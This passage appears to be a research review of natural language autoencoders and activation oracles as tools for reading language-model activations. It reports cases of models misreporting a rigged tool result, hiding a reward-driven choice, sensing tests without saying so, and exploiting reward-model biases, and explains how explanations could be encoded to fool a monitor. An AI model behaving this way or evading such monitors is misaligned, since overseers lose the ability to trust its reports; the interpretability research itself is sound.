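The average score on a new set of tests, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. One of the tests uses identical tokens from different contexts, as Jakkli and colleagues did, and the oracles improved considerably on it. Answers also became more specific, but the specificity score rose only from 0.076 to 0.205.

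Bauer and colleagues think earlier tests partly underestimated oracles. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50%, but its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. Scoring by accuracy can't fully explain oracles' poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues also used AUROC and got at most 0.60 on their own sycophancy test.

The confound remains even after these improvements. In an early experiment, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks but gave it the text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They consider that comparison too uncertain to be strong evidence. An oracle trained for one narrow task could also match a linear probe but never clearly beat one.

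### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that needs neither a question nor correct answers to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built an autoencoder whose code is a passage of English. (Chalnev arrived at a closely related design independently.) An NLA consists of two models, both of which begin as copies of the model under study:

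- The **verbalizer** receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation z of four or five short snippets.
- The **reconstructor** is cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and outputs an estimate of h.

If R(z) is that estimate, training makes the average squared distance between the two small:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

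The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average produced a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA reduced it to 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model writes nonsense, because the model was not trained to take an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut texts off at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each truncated text and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. For a passage of Korean history, its list included the formal style of a chronicle and an unfinished name that the next words had to complete. The verbalizer learns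 to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the lists. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Reinforcement learning then improves both models without any more summaries. For the open-model NLAs, each step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each one.
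3. Each explanation earns a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖², so a closer estimate earns more.
4. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations like the better ones, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to h.

An additional penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose.

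For the three Claude models in the study, this stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The explanations also became more useful on five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, so the explanations probably did not rely on a hidden code shared by the two models.

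### Checking explanations by other means

Researchers can sometimes check an explanation with an independent method. In one example, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had already computed 491 and relied on that answer instead of the tool's. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, showed the same thing.

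Deception also appeared in the explanations, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The timing supports this inference, but the attribution graphs confirmed only where the number came from, not whether the model represented its report as deceptive.

Another check is to edit an explanation and observe whether the model's behaviour changes. In this experiment, the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asks for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The explanations did mention it, so the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two outputs gave a steering direction:

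Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original)

They averaged this direction over five explanations and added it to the activation at a single token, the closing bracket of the reward formula. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random direction of the same kind. Every answer was still a number.

This is better evidence than an earlier experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in explanations of a half-written poem. The model then often rhymed with "mouse", but the edit could simply have made that word more likely. Replacing "rewarded" with "penalized" doesn't specify a number, so the effect must have come from something that influences which number the model chooses. The researchers conclude that the explanation captures the model's belief about its situation.

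Šekrst and Geld (2026) propose a weaker interpretation in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The model may respond to the added direction as it would to a prompt that penalizes even numbers. The state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief. The experiment also tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. Even if the verbalizer had never mentioned rewards, a pair of sentences written by the researchers, one with "rewarded" and the other with "penalized", might have produced an equally effective direction. The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and on sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

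### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

The largest test of NLAs concerns evaluation awareness that a model does not mention. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. In one transcript, it declined without writing anything about a test, but an explanation of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

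To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grader model found it in at least one of the 50 explanations. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader model on 97% of them.

They applied the measure to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For comparison, they used 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, a programming tool. The measure counted the model as aware of being tested in two of those transcripts (4%), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter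 summary of the work, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for ordinary use of Claude's website.

Two positives out of 50 give a rough baseline, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The low rate on Claude's website makes the contrast with evaluations more convincing.

Two more experiments changed how likely the model should be to suspect a test. In the first, the researchers took the difference between Opus 4.6's activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched control prompt, then used it to steer the model. Steering towards the test raised the measure on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. In the second, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options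 became a message that starts "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized". The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, but several differences were within the noise.

All these results move in the expected direction, but Šekrst and Geld point out that a state encoding artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have moved the same way. Rewriting a lettered question as a chatty message changes both its format and its realism, which Devbunova separated for probes. The steering result has a similar limitation. The researchers added a direction built from a statement about testing, so testing should appear more often in descriptions of the activations even if the direction didn't change what the model believed.

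Some of the explanations that the grader counted as aware describe little more than the format:

| Evaluation | Counted as aware | Not counted as aware |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario | "this is a safety evaluation context" | "2024-era AI assistant reasoning through tool availability" |
| SWE-bench (coding) | "Consistent with swebench task format" | "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" |
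| GPQA (science questions) | "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" | "Indian chemistry exam format" |

A "GPQA-style question" is a text pattern, and a model can recognise one without inferring anything about a tester's intent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the measure as relative, meaning it can rank evaluations but not estimate how strongly the model suspects a test. Its value depends partly on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. If each explanation had an independent 0.5% chance of mentioning a test, 22% of transcripts would count as aware with 50 tokens (1 − 0.995⁵⁰), 5% with 10, and 63% with 200, even though the model's state would be the same in each case. The measure can also miss obvious awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because those remarks took up only a small part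 of responses thousands of tokens long. Even explanations of tokens right next to the remarks did not mention a test.

### An audit without the training data

Earlier auditors of the hidden-objective model organism needed an SAE whose training data described the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text and gave them to automated auditors based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An auditor succeeded only if it found the root cause, which is that the model knows about documented errors in reward models and exploits them.

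Anthropic reports that, without access to the organism's training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. In a typical successful audit, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the explanations of its activations described this as one of the "known reward model biases". The SAE surfaced features for chocolate in recipes and for other individual biases, but none for the idea that connects them.

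This example shows how sentences can be more useful than a list of features. "Chocolate in recipes" is an accurate text-pattern explanation, but it leaves out why the chocolate is there. An NLA can give the reason because its vocabulary isn't limited to the features an SAE learned.

However, the reason may not have come from the activation. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the organism, so it has also learned about the errors in reward models. It might mention them when given an activation about chocolate, just as Li and colleagues' verbalizing models answered from their own knowledge. One test would be to give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 writing a chocolate recipe. If the explanations still mentioned reward-model biases, the knowledge would be coming from the verbalizer. This might not matter much to an auditor, because either source reveals what the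 organism has learned, but it matters for working out what the activations represent.

The NLA gave no benefit when auditors could search only the documents from the organism's first stage of training. In that setting, they usually found the answer by searching for "reward model".

### Invented details

NLAs often invent details. The explanation for a sentence about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, gave him three different real names, all wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked explanations from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or directly contradicted by the source text.

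A language model that read only one of these same explanations could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time, so an explanation can be wrong in most of its details and yet show what the text is about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

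More training doesn't reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that false claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. Adding a reward for accuracy can help. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a language model to reward true claims and penalize false ones during a short final stage of training, and the explanations became substantially more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague.

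Training can leave false claims in an explanation because the loss measures whether the explanation identifies the activation, not whether it is true. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation along the lines of "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The reconstructor may need only the mention of "sorry" to find the right activation, in which case it would do equally well with the rest of the sentence missing or false.

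In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested the released Qwen NLA by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative. The reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter. But paraphrasing had little effect on the reconstruction, while masking the content words made it collapse, so it seems to depend on the general subject.

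Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee explanations that a reader can trust. Let V be the verbalizer and σ any reversible rule for rewriting its explanations, such as swapping "honest" and "deceptive" wherever they occur. If the reconstructor R undoes the swap before reading, then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

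The reconstructions are identical, so the FVE is too, but a human reader would now draw the opposite conclusions. Denamganaï also describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner that comes close to this in practice. They gave an NLA a warm start with implausible explanations, and it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, although only about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible.

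### The choice of layer and quotation of the input

Each of Anthropic's NLAs reads a single layer, and the choice of layer can affect what its explanations reveal. For the hidden-objective organism, explanations from an NLA just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models. Those from an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never reward models in general. Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLA revealed the secret word in six Taboo organisms more reliably from an early layer than from the layer they had trained it on. They then built a version that reads 28 layers at once, which recovered those words more often. If an NLA's explanations at one layer don't mention something, that is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent from the model.

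NLAs also sometimes quote sentences from the input word for word. Quoting is a good way to earn the reward, because a reconstructor that has the text could compute the activation. The verbalizer can't copy everything, since an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. But it can still copy the few phrases that matter most, and then an auditor learns little from the explanation that they couldn't learn by reading the transcript.

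Both problems are harder to manage because each activation takes hundreds of tokens to explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Averaging the activations first takes less compute, but how well it works depends on how widely the information is spread. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Explanations were about equally likely to mention the invention, for instance as "mock license records", wherever in the invented passage the activation came from. Averaging over more tokens made a mention more likely until the window became longer than the passage. For Taboo words, which appeared mostly at the start of the model's turn, averaging made the results worse. The fabrication results varied a lot between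 training runs, but they suggest that at least one kind of false statement affects the activations throughout a passage.

### Richer text patterns, and something beyond them

Much of an NLA's output is text-pattern explanation. The warm start trains the verbalizer to summarize text, and most of its checkable claims are about the text. But an SAE label has to fit every passage on which a feature is active, while an NLA describes one activation at a time, so it can mention a combination of circumstances that no single feature represents.

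These descriptions can also name properties of a text that are hard to define by wording. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it did better with explanations of its own activations than with the text. Its activations evidently encoded information that it couldn't report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate from the text alone, so the text did contain the evidence. In cases like these, the NLA is naming a subtle pattern in the text.

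Other results can't be explained by the NLA rebuilding the text the model read. The forum post *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* describes a test in which a model read the same neutral text with and without an added concept vector. An NLA named the concept in 46% of cases with the vector and in none without it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs the difference between the activations of a Taboo organism and those of the model it came from, and recovered the secret word for most of the organisms. Information from a model's weights or from steering can therefore reach the explanation even when it is not in the text.

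Both of these experiments recovered concepts, such as "moon". But deception and evaluation awareness involve what a model believes or intends, and Chalmers distinguishes such attitudes from concepts. A verbalizer that has learned to write about models' thoughts might write "the model knows this is false" just because the surrounding text looks suspicious.

Denamganaï tested how well a reader can use explanations to tell true accounts from false ones. A language model wrote a short true account of each conversation, along with altered versions that contained one or two false claims. A judge model then tried to rank the true account above the others. The score is the share of the possible improvement over a judge with mismatched evidence:

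gain = (AUROC − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With a baseline of 0.60, for example, an AUROC of 0.65 closes 12.5% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Judges that read the transcript closed 92% to 100% of the gap, while those that read the NLA's explanation closed 12% for a Qwen model and about 25% for a Gemma model. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, a task closer to the NLA's training objective.

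All of those accounts concerned the text, so Denamganaï also tested a fact about the model's processing: whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. An activation oracle also recovered little of the information. Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs did somewhat better on a related test at first, but stopped improving after the first fifth of training. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

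For beliefs and intentions there is usually no such second run to provide the answer, but model organisms are a partial substitute. The Bird Labs organism gives nearly the same denial to enterprise and free customers, and only the enterprise denial is clearly false. An auditor could explain the activations on both denials with a verbalizer made from the ordinary model, which has never learned the secret. If the explanations described only the enterprise denial as false, even after the auditor removed any mention of the customer's tier from both sets, they would contain information that no reader could get from the words of the denial.
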